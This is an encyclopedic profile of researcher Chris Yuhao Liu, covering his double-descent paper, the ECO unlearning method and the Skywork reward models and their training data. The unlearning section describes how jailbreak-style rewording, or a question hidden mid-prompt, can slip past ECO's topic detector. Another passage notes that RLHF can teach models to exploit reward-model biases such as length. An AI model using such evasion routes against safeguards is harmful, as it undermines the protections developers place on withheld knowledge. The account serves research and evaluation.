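# Chris Yuhao Liu: research on machine unlearning and reward models

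## Liu's career and how reward models work

Chris Yuhao Liu is a computer scientist who works on machine unlearning and reward models for large language models. Machine unlearning makes a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted book. Reward models score a language model's answers by how well they match what people prefer. Liu began studying unlearning as a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and works on reward models with Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. Liu is first author of the papers on both generations of Skywork's reward models.

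### Posts and papers

Liu's whole university career has been at Santa Cruz. According to Liu's CV, last updated in October 2023, Liu studied there for a bachelor's degree from September 2017 to March 2021 and a master's degree from September 2021 to June 2023, then began a doctorate in September 2023. Liu's doctoral advisers are Jeffrey Flanigan, who had supervised Liu's research since April 2020, and Yang Liu, who took on Chris Liu as a research intern in June 2022. The CV lists machine unlearning as Liu's current subject. An earlier subject was double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. The CV also lists a course project in which Liu used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write extra training text for a classifier.

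The computer science bibliography dblp lists eleven works by Liu from December 2023 to November 2025, and a twelfth followed in June 2026. Each date below is that of the work's first preprint, except for the journal article.

| Date | Subject | Liu's place among the authors | Main collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Double descent | 1st of 2 | Jeffrey Flanigan |
| June 2024 | Unlearning by corrupting prompts | 1st of 4 | Yaxuan Wang, Jeffrey Flanigan, Yang Liu |
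| October 2024 | Unlearning by adjusting the training loss | 3rd of 9 | Yaxuan Wang, Yang Liu |
| October 2024 | First Skywork reward models | 1st of 9 | Liang Zeng, Jiacai Liu, Jujie He, Yahui Zhou |
| December 2024 | Reinforcement learning for multi-step reasoning | 3rd of 8 | Jiacai Liu, Liang Zeng, Yahui Zhou |
| 2025 (journal) | Overview of unlearning for language models | 8th of 14 | Sijia Liu, Yang Liu |
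| May 2025 | Unlearning while the model generates text | 2nd of 8 | Zhijie Deng |
| May 2025 | Skywork's open reasoning models | 3rd of 17 | Jujie He, Jiacai Liu, Liang Zeng, Yahui Zhou |
| June 2025 | Training data for software engineering | 5th of 11 | Liang Zeng, Jujie He, Yahui Zhou |
| July 2025 | Second Skywork reward models | 1st of 12 | Liang Zeng, Jujie He, Jiacai Liu, Yahui Zhou |
| November 2025 | Unlearning by detection and reasoning | 2nd of 7 | Yaxuan Wang, Yang Liu |
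| June 2026 | Benchmark for AI agents | Data contributor | Several hundred authors |

Four of these papers later appeared at major conferences. dblp lists the June 2024 paper on corrupting prompts at NeurIPS 2024 and the October 2024 paper on adjusting the training loss at ICLR 2025. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists the December 2024 paper on reasoning at NeurIPS 2025 and the second reward-model paper at ICLR 2026. Both ML Anthology entries omit Yahui Zhou, the last author on the preprints.

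The table shows that Liu's university and company work overlapped, and the affiliations on the papers confirm it. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), dated 24 October, lists Skywork AI and Kunlun as the authors' institution and marks Liu and Liang Zeng as equal contributors. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), dated one week later, on 31 October, lists all four authors at Santa Cruz. The same Liu worked on both papers. The CV and the code for the unlearning paper both use the account name chrisliu298. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the profile under that name belongs to the Skywork organization and lists papers from both groups as its owner's work.

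The overlap seems to have lasted into 2026. The March 2026 version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still gives the address "2050 Research, Skywork AI". *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) then lists Liu under Santa Cruz. Its benchmark tests AI agents on 1,490 pieces of professional work from 55 digital industries, and Liu is listed first among the data contributors. The best agent in the main results, OpenAI's Codex running the since-superseded GPT-5.5, fully completed 24% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest.

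Kunlun is the parent of Skywork AI, which publishes open models and datasets. 2050 Research, the unit named on the second reward-model paper, describes its mission as fundamental research toward artificial general intelligence and recruits scientists and interns in Singapore. It pays doctoral students to work there only if they are enrolled at partner universities in Singapore, so Liu's doctorate at Santa Cruz does not qualify. Liu's title at Skywork, the dates of the job, and whether Liu has finished the doctorate are unclear.

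The name Yang Liu appears on four of the five unlearning papers and on all five Skywork papers, where it always comes just before Yahui Zhou's at the end of the preprint's author list. The Yang Liu on the unlearning papers is very probably the Santa Cruz adviser. The Skywork author could be the same person, which would explain how a student in California came to work with a Chinese company, but the name is common. Sun and colleagues list two people called Yang Liu, one at Santa Cruz and one at North Carolina Central University. The Skywork papers give no university address for their Yang Liu, but this proves little, because they also give none for Chris Yuhao Liu, who was publishing from Santa Cruz at the time. Because no source shows whether the adviser and the Skywork author are the same person, it is safer to treat them as possibly different people.

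Liu is not known to have discussed AI alignment or risk in any talk, interview or essay. An older copy of Liu's Hugging Face profile lists only "Alignment" under interests, and the copy from June 2026 lists "None yet".

### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model first learns to continue text, but that skill alone does not make its answers useful. A program can check some answers, such as sums or code that has tests, but no such program exists for judging whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is justified. People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and reward modeling starts from these preferences.

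A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better ("chosen") and one as worse ("rejected"). In an example from their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues mark a refusal as chosen and a detailed procedure as rejected for the prompt "How to make a bomb?" For "How to make a cake?" they mark the procedure as chosen and the refusal as rejected, because refusing is unhelpful there. A person or another language model can judge the responses, and developers collect such pairs in bulk. Liu and colleagues note that Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 on about 1.5 million public examples and 1.4 million of its own.

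A reward model generalizes from these comparisons to responses that nobody has compared. Engineers usually build one by taking an existing language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number, which is the score for one response to a prompt. Researchers call this a discriminative reward model, and all the Skywork-Reward models are of this type.

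The two main alternatives are LLM judges and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to choose the better of two responses. It can explain its choice in words, but it was not trained specifically to rank responses. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Developers can still score a response by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the model before that training. Liu and colleagues judged in 2024 that DPO models were generally worse at scoring than either of the other types.

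### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a rule that turns a preference pair into a correction. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. Their model gives every item a positive strength s, and item A beats item B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). If the strength is written as e^r, where r is the item's score, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

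P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response at 3 and the rejected one at 1. The gap is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The model has the order right and is fairly confident, so training has little to correct. If it instead scores the chosen response at 0.5 and the rejected one at 1.5, the gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

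The strength of the correction depends on the slope of this curve, which equals one minus the probability. The slope is 0.12 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the pair in the wrong order produces a correction about six times as strong. This makes training efficient when the labels are right, but it does damage when a label is wrong. If the labels of the first pair were swapped by mistake, the gap would become −2 and the loss would rise to 2.13, about 17 times its earlier value, and training would move the model strongly away from a correct judgment. This is one reason so much of Liu's work on reward models concerns selecting and checking data.

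The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and comparing the scores of answers to different prompts can be misleading.

### What reward models are for, and how to test them

Reward models are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the cycle repeats with new responses. This takes more scores than human judges could provide, so the reward model stands in for them.

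RLHF reinforces whatever responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. For example, annotators and models often favor longer answers, and a reward model that has learned this preference will train the language model to pad its answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model's error. Where a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can avoid the problem by using that check as the reward. But complex human preferences often don't reduce to simple rules, as Liu and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, so a learned reward model is still useful for them.

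Best-of-N is a simpler use of a reward model that leaves the language model unchanged. The system generates N responses to a prompt, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. If a language model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time and makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. A perfect reward model would achieve that success rate by always picking a right attempt when there is one, while random scoring would leave the rate at 30%. Making eight attempts takes eight times as much generation, plus the scoring.

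Researchers use benchmarks to compare reward models without running this whole process. Nathan Lambert and colleagues released the first, RewardBench, in 2024. It contains prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. Random scoring would get about half of these pairs right.

RewardBench quickly became the standard ranking, but it tests less than RLHF or best-of-N requires. It checks only which score is higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. Picking the best of several responses is also harder than ordering two. If its errors were independent, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score the best of four responses above the other three only 73% of the time.

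High scores on RewardBench are also a poor guide to performance on other tests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other tests did not consistently improve. For example, the revised version of the larger of their first Skywork reward models scores 94.3 on RewardBench, against 86.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o used as an LLM judge. On the six other benchmarks in the comparison, the Skywork model averages 67.4 and GPT-4o averages 67.7.

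## Research at UC Santa Cruz on double descent and unlearning, 2023 to 2025

Liu's first listed paper, written with Jeffrey Flanigan in 2023, is about double descent, a puzzle in how models generalize. Liu then worked on unlearning. The main result was a 2024 method that scrambles questions about a topic so that a language model responds as if it had not been trained on it.

### When double descent appears

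In double descent, a model's error on new data peaks as the model grows, then falls again. This is puzzling because a model with too many parameters fits the quirks of its training examples, so in the traditional view its error should keep rising. The peak occurs near the point where the number of parameters, P, equals the number of training examples, N, and the model has just enough freedom to fit every example. In practice the peak is often weak or missing, even without steps to prevent overfitting.

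In *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Liu and Flanigan (2023) offer one explanation for the missing peaks. They argue that the peak appears if and only if the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training, reaches a sufficiently low training loss. Learning rate, batch size, initialization and the scaling of the data all affect the peak, and they attribute these effects to how easily the optimizer can reach that loss.

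Most of the experiments use random feature models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A fixed random layer transforms each image, and training adjusts only a linear classifier on top. This let Liu and Flanigan easily vary P and measure the condition number of the features, the ratio of the feature matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. When this number is high, gradient descent moves quickly in some directions and very slowly in others. The condition number is highest at P = N, so optimization is hardest where the peak should be. Leaving the data unnormalized or shrinking the features worsened the conditioning, kept the training loss high and removed the peak. Low learning rates and large batches also removed it, by slowing the optimizer directly.

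In the most convincing experiment, Liu and Flanigan changed only the length of training. They trained the slow settings for ten times as long, up to 10,000 passes through the data, and the peak came back in every case. With the low learning rate and the large batch, the error curves then matched those of the faster settings exactly. Results for two-layer neural networks were consistent with those for the random feature models.

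Liu and Flanigan conclude that double descent is unlikely to be a problem in real-world machine learning. To bring the peak back, they usually had to keep training 200 to 400 times longer after the model had fitted its training set perfectly, which nobody would do with a large model. The inference is sensible, but the experiments cover only small models and simple image data. The rule also doesn't specify how low a "sufficiently low" loss is, so it explains a missing peak better than it predicts one. They call the results "almost obvious" in hindsight and present the unified explanation as the new part.

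### What unlearning tries to achieve

Machine unlearning starts from a trained model and a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The rest of the training data is the retain set. The ideal result is the retained model, the one the developer would get by training again from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to approximate the retained model.

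Most methods change the model's weights. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, describe the usual objective as a sum of two losses:

minimize: forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the model away from the forget set, the retain loss preserves everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. The crudest forget loss rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly, which often ruins the whole model. Gentler versions still tend to damage related knowledge, because facts about one person or subject overlap with facts about others. These methods also require more computation as the model gets larger.

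In the 2024 paper on Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), Liu and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and judge unlearning by the model's outputs. They choose a set of measures, such as accuracy or similarity to a copyrighted text, and require the unlearned model to score about the same as the retained model on each, whether the prompts concern the forget set, the retain set or neither. They call this goal weak unlearning because it puts no condition on what the weights contain.

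### How ECO works

ECO uses a detector, a small language model that the developer fine-tunes to estimate the probability that a prompt concerns the forbidden topic. If the probability is above a threshold, ECO corrupts the prompt before sending it to the main model. Otherwise, it sends the prompt unchanged.

ECO corrupts the prompt after the model has turned each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. ECO adds random noise to these numbers or sets some of them to zero. The main model then processes the corrupted prompt as usual, so its answer is based on a damaged version of the question. In the TOFU tests described below, another small model finds the names in the prompt so that ECO can target them.

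The noise has to be strong enough to hide the topic, but the output should still resemble that of a retained model. Liu and colleagues control it with a single number, the strength σ. Since the retained model doesn't exist, they estimate how it would score. On four-option questions about a topic it never learned, for instance, it should get about 25% right by guessing. They define d(σ) as the average gap between the corrupted model's scores and these estimates, and reduce it by finite differences:

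slope = [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

new σ = σ − η × slope

Here μ is a small test step and η sets how far to move. Suppose the strength σ is 1.0 and μ is 0.1, and the gap is 8 percentage points at σ = 1.1 and 12 points at σ = 0.9. The slope is −20, so with η = 0.01, σ rises to 1.2. The procedure uses only the model's outputs, so the developer does not have to compute gradients through a model with billions of parameters.

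Liu and colleagues reject returning a fixed refusal whenever a detector flags a question, because a retained model would be very unlikely to refuse. It would treat the question like any other and probably get it wrong, so a fixed refusal fails their definition of unlearning. Their objection is about the definition rather than safety, since under their threat model either a wrong answer or a refusal is acceptable for questions about a protected person. ECO's outputs don't always meet the definition either. When asked which awards a fictitious author had won, the corrupted model replied "? I'm just an award giver." In another example it returned nothing.

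### Results on hazardous knowledge and fictitious authors

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests whether a model has lost knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods. Good unlearning should bring accuracy down to about 25% without changing scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

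The main rival in the ECO paper is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which retrains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal activity. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters:

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
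| RMU | 29.7% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
| ECO | 24.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 58.9% |

RMU barely changes accuracy on chemistry, while ECO reduces accuracy to chance on all three subjects without lowering the MMLU score. The difference is larger when the subject to be removed is closely related to one that should be kept. Liu and colleagues tried to remove law, economics and physics from Zephyr-7B while keeping jurisprudence, econometrics and mathematics. RMU cut accuracy on jurisprudence from 74.1% to 37.0%, and ECO left it at 74.1%.

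They then ran WMDP on 100 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, using the noise strength they had tuned on Zephyr-7B. Across the 78 general-purpose models, average accuracy in biology fell from 64.3% to 25.0%, and no model stayed far above chance. This shows that the corruption works across models without new tuning. The detector receives only the prompt, so its output is the same for every model, and the 100 runs do not test it 100 separate times.

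TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests whether a model can forget individuals. It contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also train a true retained model for comparison. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned and retained models favor true answers over false ones. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference between them.

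For Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 10% forget set, the version of ECO that zeroes parts of the embedding scored 0.97 and kept the model's general usefulness at 0.62, compared with 0.63 originally. One method that changes the model's weights scored 0.18 but reduced usefulness to zero. Among the weight-changing methods that left the model usable, the best scored 0.08 and reduced usefulness to 0.50. ECO's score depended on the type of corruption, and some kinds of random noise scored below 0.01 on the same test when Liu and colleagues reused a strength tuned for another setting. The type of corruption made less difference on copyrighted text, where ECO reduced the similarity between the model's output and BBC News articles almost to the level of a model that had not been trained on them.

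### What the results depend on

ECO hides a model's knowledge without removing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the detector and ask the original question. The method therefore protects only a model that its owner serves through a chat window or programming interface, which is the setting the paper assumes. The experiments use open-weight models, which ECO does not protect once they are released.

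The detector also explains why ECO reduces ordinary performance so little. Prompts that the detector doesn't flag reach the original model unchanged, so performance falls only when it flags a prompt by mistake. A prompt it wrongly lets through exposes the original model's full knowledge. Comparing ECO with RMU therefore partly means comparing a filter with a change to the model, and the central question is how well the filter works on prompts unlike those in its training data.

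The paper's evidence on this is mixed. The TOFU detector made no errors on the standard questions, but it had trained on the entire forget set. When people rewrote those questions, it missed 1.5% of the rephrased ones and 7.5% of those with text resembling a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safeguards. Further training on synthetic examples cut these rates to 0.5% and 1.75%. In a harder WMDP test, where the detector had seen only two chemistry questions, it missed about 27% of the hazardous questions. A more cautious threshold reduced this to about 13% but caused more false alarms. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a question in the middle of a long prompt, beyond the part the detector reads, unless the developer scans the prompt in overlapping pieces.

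### Independent tests

In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported a serious flaw in the first version. The test software put a line naming the subject above every question. The harmless MMLU subjects often included the word "college" and the WMDP subjects did not, so the detector had learned to classify questions by that line instead of by their content. Without the line, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues confirmed the problem in their October 2024 revision. They generated 3,000 new synthetic questions, trained a different detector without the subject line, and report low error rates for the revised detectors.

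Thaker and colleagues also put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should remember. A retained model gets the first wrong and the second right. ECO makes one decision for the whole prompt, so it tends either to reveal both answers or to spoil both. TOFU is an easy test of detection, because a simple search for the authors' names in the question and answer caught at least 99.7% of the forget set without blocking any question it should have allowed.

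Questions that never name the author are harder. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked about "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". On such questions, ECO reduced leaks by only 11.2% compared with the original model, and RMU by 6.7%. Their own method, which checks the answer instead of the question, achieved a 69.2% reduction on TOFU. Kim and colleagues were proposing a competing method and used different detectors from those in the ECO paper, so the exact figure may not apply to Liu's version. Still, one would expect this weakness in a method that inspects only the question.

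Their WMDP test also casts doubt on how closely ECO imitates a retained model. Liu and colleagues had counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scored highest as its answer, so it always appeared to choose one. Kim and colleagues let the model write a reply. On the biology questions, Zephyr-7B with ECO named one of the offered answers only 1.6% of the time, against 97% without unlearning. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would still pick an option. Accuracy near 25% in the original test therefore shows that the knowledge is hard to get at, but not that the model behaves like a retained model. Fan and colleagues studied twelve methods that change the weights, including RMU, and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates unlearning for these too.

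*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most recent and most favorable independent result for ECO. It tests unlearning in AI agents, which can leak a secret through their reasoning, tool calls or summaries as well as their final answers. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent leaks the secret, loses other knowledge or stops working properly. For personal details stored in the weights, ECO scored 0.91 on Mistral-7B and 0.92 on Qwen3.5-9B. None of the twenty published weight-based methods demonstrably removed the secret, and only the kind of input corruption ECO uses achieved selective forgetting. However, the top-ranked method changed from one base model to another, so these scores may not carry over to other models.

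These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. ECO seems to work well when the prompt reveals its subject and poorly when it doesn't. Yu and colleagues give "What is Robert Gill's date of birth?" as an example question, and a detector can easily recognize a name. The language of the prompt may also matter. In a test described in *ICCU* (2026), a guardrail classifier, which is a detector of the same general kind, handled paraphrases but did much worse on translated questions.

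### Liu's other unlearning papers

dblp lists four more works on unlearning that Liu co-authored. "Rethinking machine unlearning for large language models", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is an overview of the field. Its first author is Sijia Liu, who also worked on the benchmark study by Fan and colleagues.

"LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data", led by Yaxuan Wang and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, describes a method that, unlike ECO, changes the model itself by adjusting the training loss. The method is distinctive in needing no retain set, which is useful when a developer no longer has the original training data or cannot say which parts of it to protect.

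GUARD and DRAGON follow ECO in detecting a forbidden request and then intervening. GUARD, led by Zhijie Deng and posted in May 2025, intervenes in the answer instead of the prompt, restricting what the model may write as it generates text. DRAGON, led by Wang and posted in November 2025, adds reasoning to the model's context, the text it reads before answering. Both replace ECO's noise with a more controlled response, but neither can intervene on a request that its detector misses.

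## The first Skywork reward models and the reasoning work that followed, 2024 to mid-2025

Skywork AI released its first two reward models in September 2024. The larger one is based on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model, and the smaller one on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That month they ranked first and third on RewardBench. Skywork's citation on the project page lists only Liu and Liang Zeng, the equal contributors to the paper that followed in October.

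The models are ordinary discriminative reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues used only about 80,000 preference pairs, all from public sources, while other developers typically used several hundred thousand to over a million.

The project page gives example scores for a word problem in which Jane has nine apples left to share equally with two siblings. One response correctly divides nine by three, and the other divides by two. The 27B model scores the right response at 4.6 and the wrong one at −18.1, while the 8B model gives 13.7 and −9.2. The scores differ between the models, but the gap between right and wrong is about 23 for both, and the loss depends only on that gap.

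### How Liu and colleagues built Preference 80K

Liu and colleagues started with seven public datasets containing about 378,000 pairs and kept 81,973:

| Dataset | Content | Judge of the responses | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | General prompts, mostly from shared chats | People | 7,221 |
| OffsetBias | Rejected responses that look good but contain errors | GPT-4 | 8,504 |
| WildGuardMix | Adversarial prompts about safety | People | 6,709 |
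| Magpie Ultra | Text by Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM | 27,785 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | Text by Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM | 29,682 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | Text by Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM | 2,030 |
| Magpie Air | Text by Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM | 42 |

The four Magpie datasets are entirely synthetic. A language model, given only the opening of a chat, made up both the user's question and the answers. ArmoRM, an earlier open reward model, then scored five responses to each question. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

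Magpie made up about 93% of the original pairs. To keep it from overwhelming the other sources, Liu and colleagues ranked its pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two responses. They kept the top 30% of the math pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. Math made up half of the remaining Magpie data.

In this ranking, ArmoRM often scored responses from the small Llama 3 8B above those from the 70B models. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected for it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from every Magpie Air score and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 version of Magpie Pro. This left almost none of Magpie Air's original 98,000 pairs. They report that the offsets worked, but they did not search for the best values.

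ArmoRM therefore had a large influence on the result, since it labeled 73% of the final pairs and also selected which pairs to keep. The bias toward small models did not necessarily distort the labels, because both responses in a Magpie pair come from the same model. Any other errors in ArmoRM's scoring would have passed into the data.

Liu and colleagues used a different filter for the safety pairs, which came from WildGuardMix and included both harmful and harmless prompts. An early Skywork reward model, trained on the other sources, already handled the plain prompts well, so they kept only the adversarial ones, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. Training on all of these pairs reduced the model's general performance more than it improved safety, so they kept only the pairs that the early model had ranked correctly. This improved safety and left general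 performance almost unchanged.

Training a model on pairs it already ranks correctly still widens the gap between the two scores, though only slightly. The filter probably also removed some wrong labels. However, the final model never trained on the adversarial prompts on which its predecessor had failed, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

### Sources mattered more than filtering

To measure the value of the data, Liu and colleagues trained the same two language models on three datasets and compared their RewardBench scores. The first dataset was Preference 700K, an existing mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources.

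| Training data | 27B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All 378,000 pairs from the seven sources | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Preference 80K | 93.8 | 92.5 |

The 27B model gained 5.7 points in total, 4.5 from the change of sources and 1.2 from filtering. For the 8B model, the split was 4.9 and 0.7. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right public datasets, although Liu and colleagues emphasize careful filtering. The filtering result is more impressive for how little data it required, since about a fifth of the data produced a slightly better model. The 1.2 points may not come entirely from better pairs. Both runs went through their data twice, so at the same batch size the run on 378,000 pairs involved more than four times as much training.

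Most of the improvement was in Chat Hard, RewardBench's category of adversarial pairs. The 27B model scored 71.7 there when trained on Preference 700K and 91.4 when trained on Preference 80K. Because the overall score is the average of four categories, this accounts for 4.9 of the 5.7 points gained. OffsetBias probably contributed, since its rejected responses, like those in Chat Hard, are wrong answers that look right. Scores on ordinary chat, the easiest kind of comparison, fell from 97.5 to 95.8.

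### Bradley-Terry and seven alternatives

Liu and colleagues also tested whether another loss would work better than Bradley-Terry. They trained the 27B model with eight losses and measured each version on RewardBench:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
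| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Focal loss makes training concentrate on difficult pairs. If p is the model's probability that the chosen response wins, it multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

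focal loss = −log p × (1 − p)^γ

With γ = 2, a pair with a score gap of 2 has a loss of 0.002, compared with 0.13 under Bradley-Terry. A wrongly ordered pair with a gap of −1 still has a loss of 0.70. Hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches a fixed margin, while margin mean squared error pushes every gap toward that margin, including gaps that are already larger.

Cross-entropy is the only clear failure. It scores the two responses separately:

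cross-entropy loss = −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected))

This pushes the scores of all chosen responses above zero and those of all rejected responses below it. But a decent answer can beat a poor one and lose to an excellent one, so its score doesn't clearly belong on either side of zero. That probably explains much of the drop in Chat, where both responses may be acceptable.

The differences at the top are too small to show that one loss is better. A gap of 0.1 points is roughly three of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and Liu and colleagues give one score per loss and don't measure how much it would vary between training runs. The version with temperature divides the score gap by a constant, which the model can undo by rescaling its scores, so both Bradley-Terry versions favor the same rankings, yet their RewardBench scores differ by 0.1. Standard Bradley-Terry has the highest average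 but doesn't come first in any category. Liu and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms" the alternatives is therefore too strong. The results still support using it as the default, since none of the more complicated losses brought a clear benefit.

### The contamination of RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were writing the October paper, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra might overlap with the benchmark's test prompts. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the Magpie Ultra questions, had seen the test prompts during training. A model that generates questions can reproduce ones it has memorized. RewardBench also includes prompts from older collections, some of which draw on widely used training data, so the overlap could have arisen without anyone copying the test.

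The RewardBench maintainers supplied a script that looks for shared runs of seven to thirteen words. It flagged 5,402 prompts in Preference 80K. Liu and colleagues removed the 4,957 flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra and released the remaining pairs, about 77,000, as v0.2. The original dataset became v0.1.

The cleaning was less complete when measured by benchmark prompts. The number of RewardBench prompts that matched something in the training data fell from 673 to 460. Liu and colleagues consider the remaining scattered matches probably harmless. They also trained models without any of the matching prompts and got almost the same scores as with v0.2.

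After Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs and retrained the models, the 27B model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8B model's from 92.5 to 93.1. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences different from those RewardBench measures. The retraining also differed in using a small validation set to decide when to stop, which may have contributed to the gains. The overlap was less serious than if the training data had contained RewardBench's own responses and labels, because only the prompts matched, while the responses came from Llama and the labels from ArmoRM. The overlap also doesn't explain the advantage over Preference 700K, in which the script flagged 15,349 prompts.

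Liu and colleagues write that scores rose in every category except Chat, but in their table the 27B model rose from 95.8 to 96.1 on Chat and fell from 91.4 to 89.9 on Chat Hard. The project page gives different results for the same model: 94.4 overall, an unchanged 95.8 on Chat, and 91.9 on Chat Hard. The statement fits those results, so they may have based it on an earlier or later test.

Later tests do not clearly show whether the cleaning helped. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues compared the old and new models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench. The 27B model's average rose from 70.5 to 71.2, while the 8B model's fell from 70.1 to 69.1. The whole drop comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a reward model. The 8B model's score there fell from 71.8 to 64.7.

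That figure may be wrong. The cleaned 8B model reportedly scored lower on RM-Bench's easy pairs than on its normal ones, which no other model in the comparison did. Liu and colleagues also published a score of 72.1 for the same model on the same benchmark, which would make its average 70.2 and eliminate the drop. The safest reading is that removing the overlap made little difference to the models' general quality.

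### Higher scores and wide use

Liu and colleagues trained higher-scoring models that they did not release. After the September launch, they inspected Preference 80K by hand, filtered it further with several language models and kept 66,000 pairs. The 27B model trained on these pairs scored 96.3, and the 8B model scored 94.9. Adding 20,000 Magpie pairs that they had discarded raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5.

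They held these models back for testing in Skywork's RLHF pipeline. They wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected "overfitting or genuinely improved reward signals", meaning that the models might have improved on RewardBench without becoming better at training language models. The worry was reasonable because RewardBench was the only public benchmark in the paper and is a poor guide to performance on other tests. Repeatedly adjusting a dataset and checking the results on the same test also tends to favor choices that suit that test.

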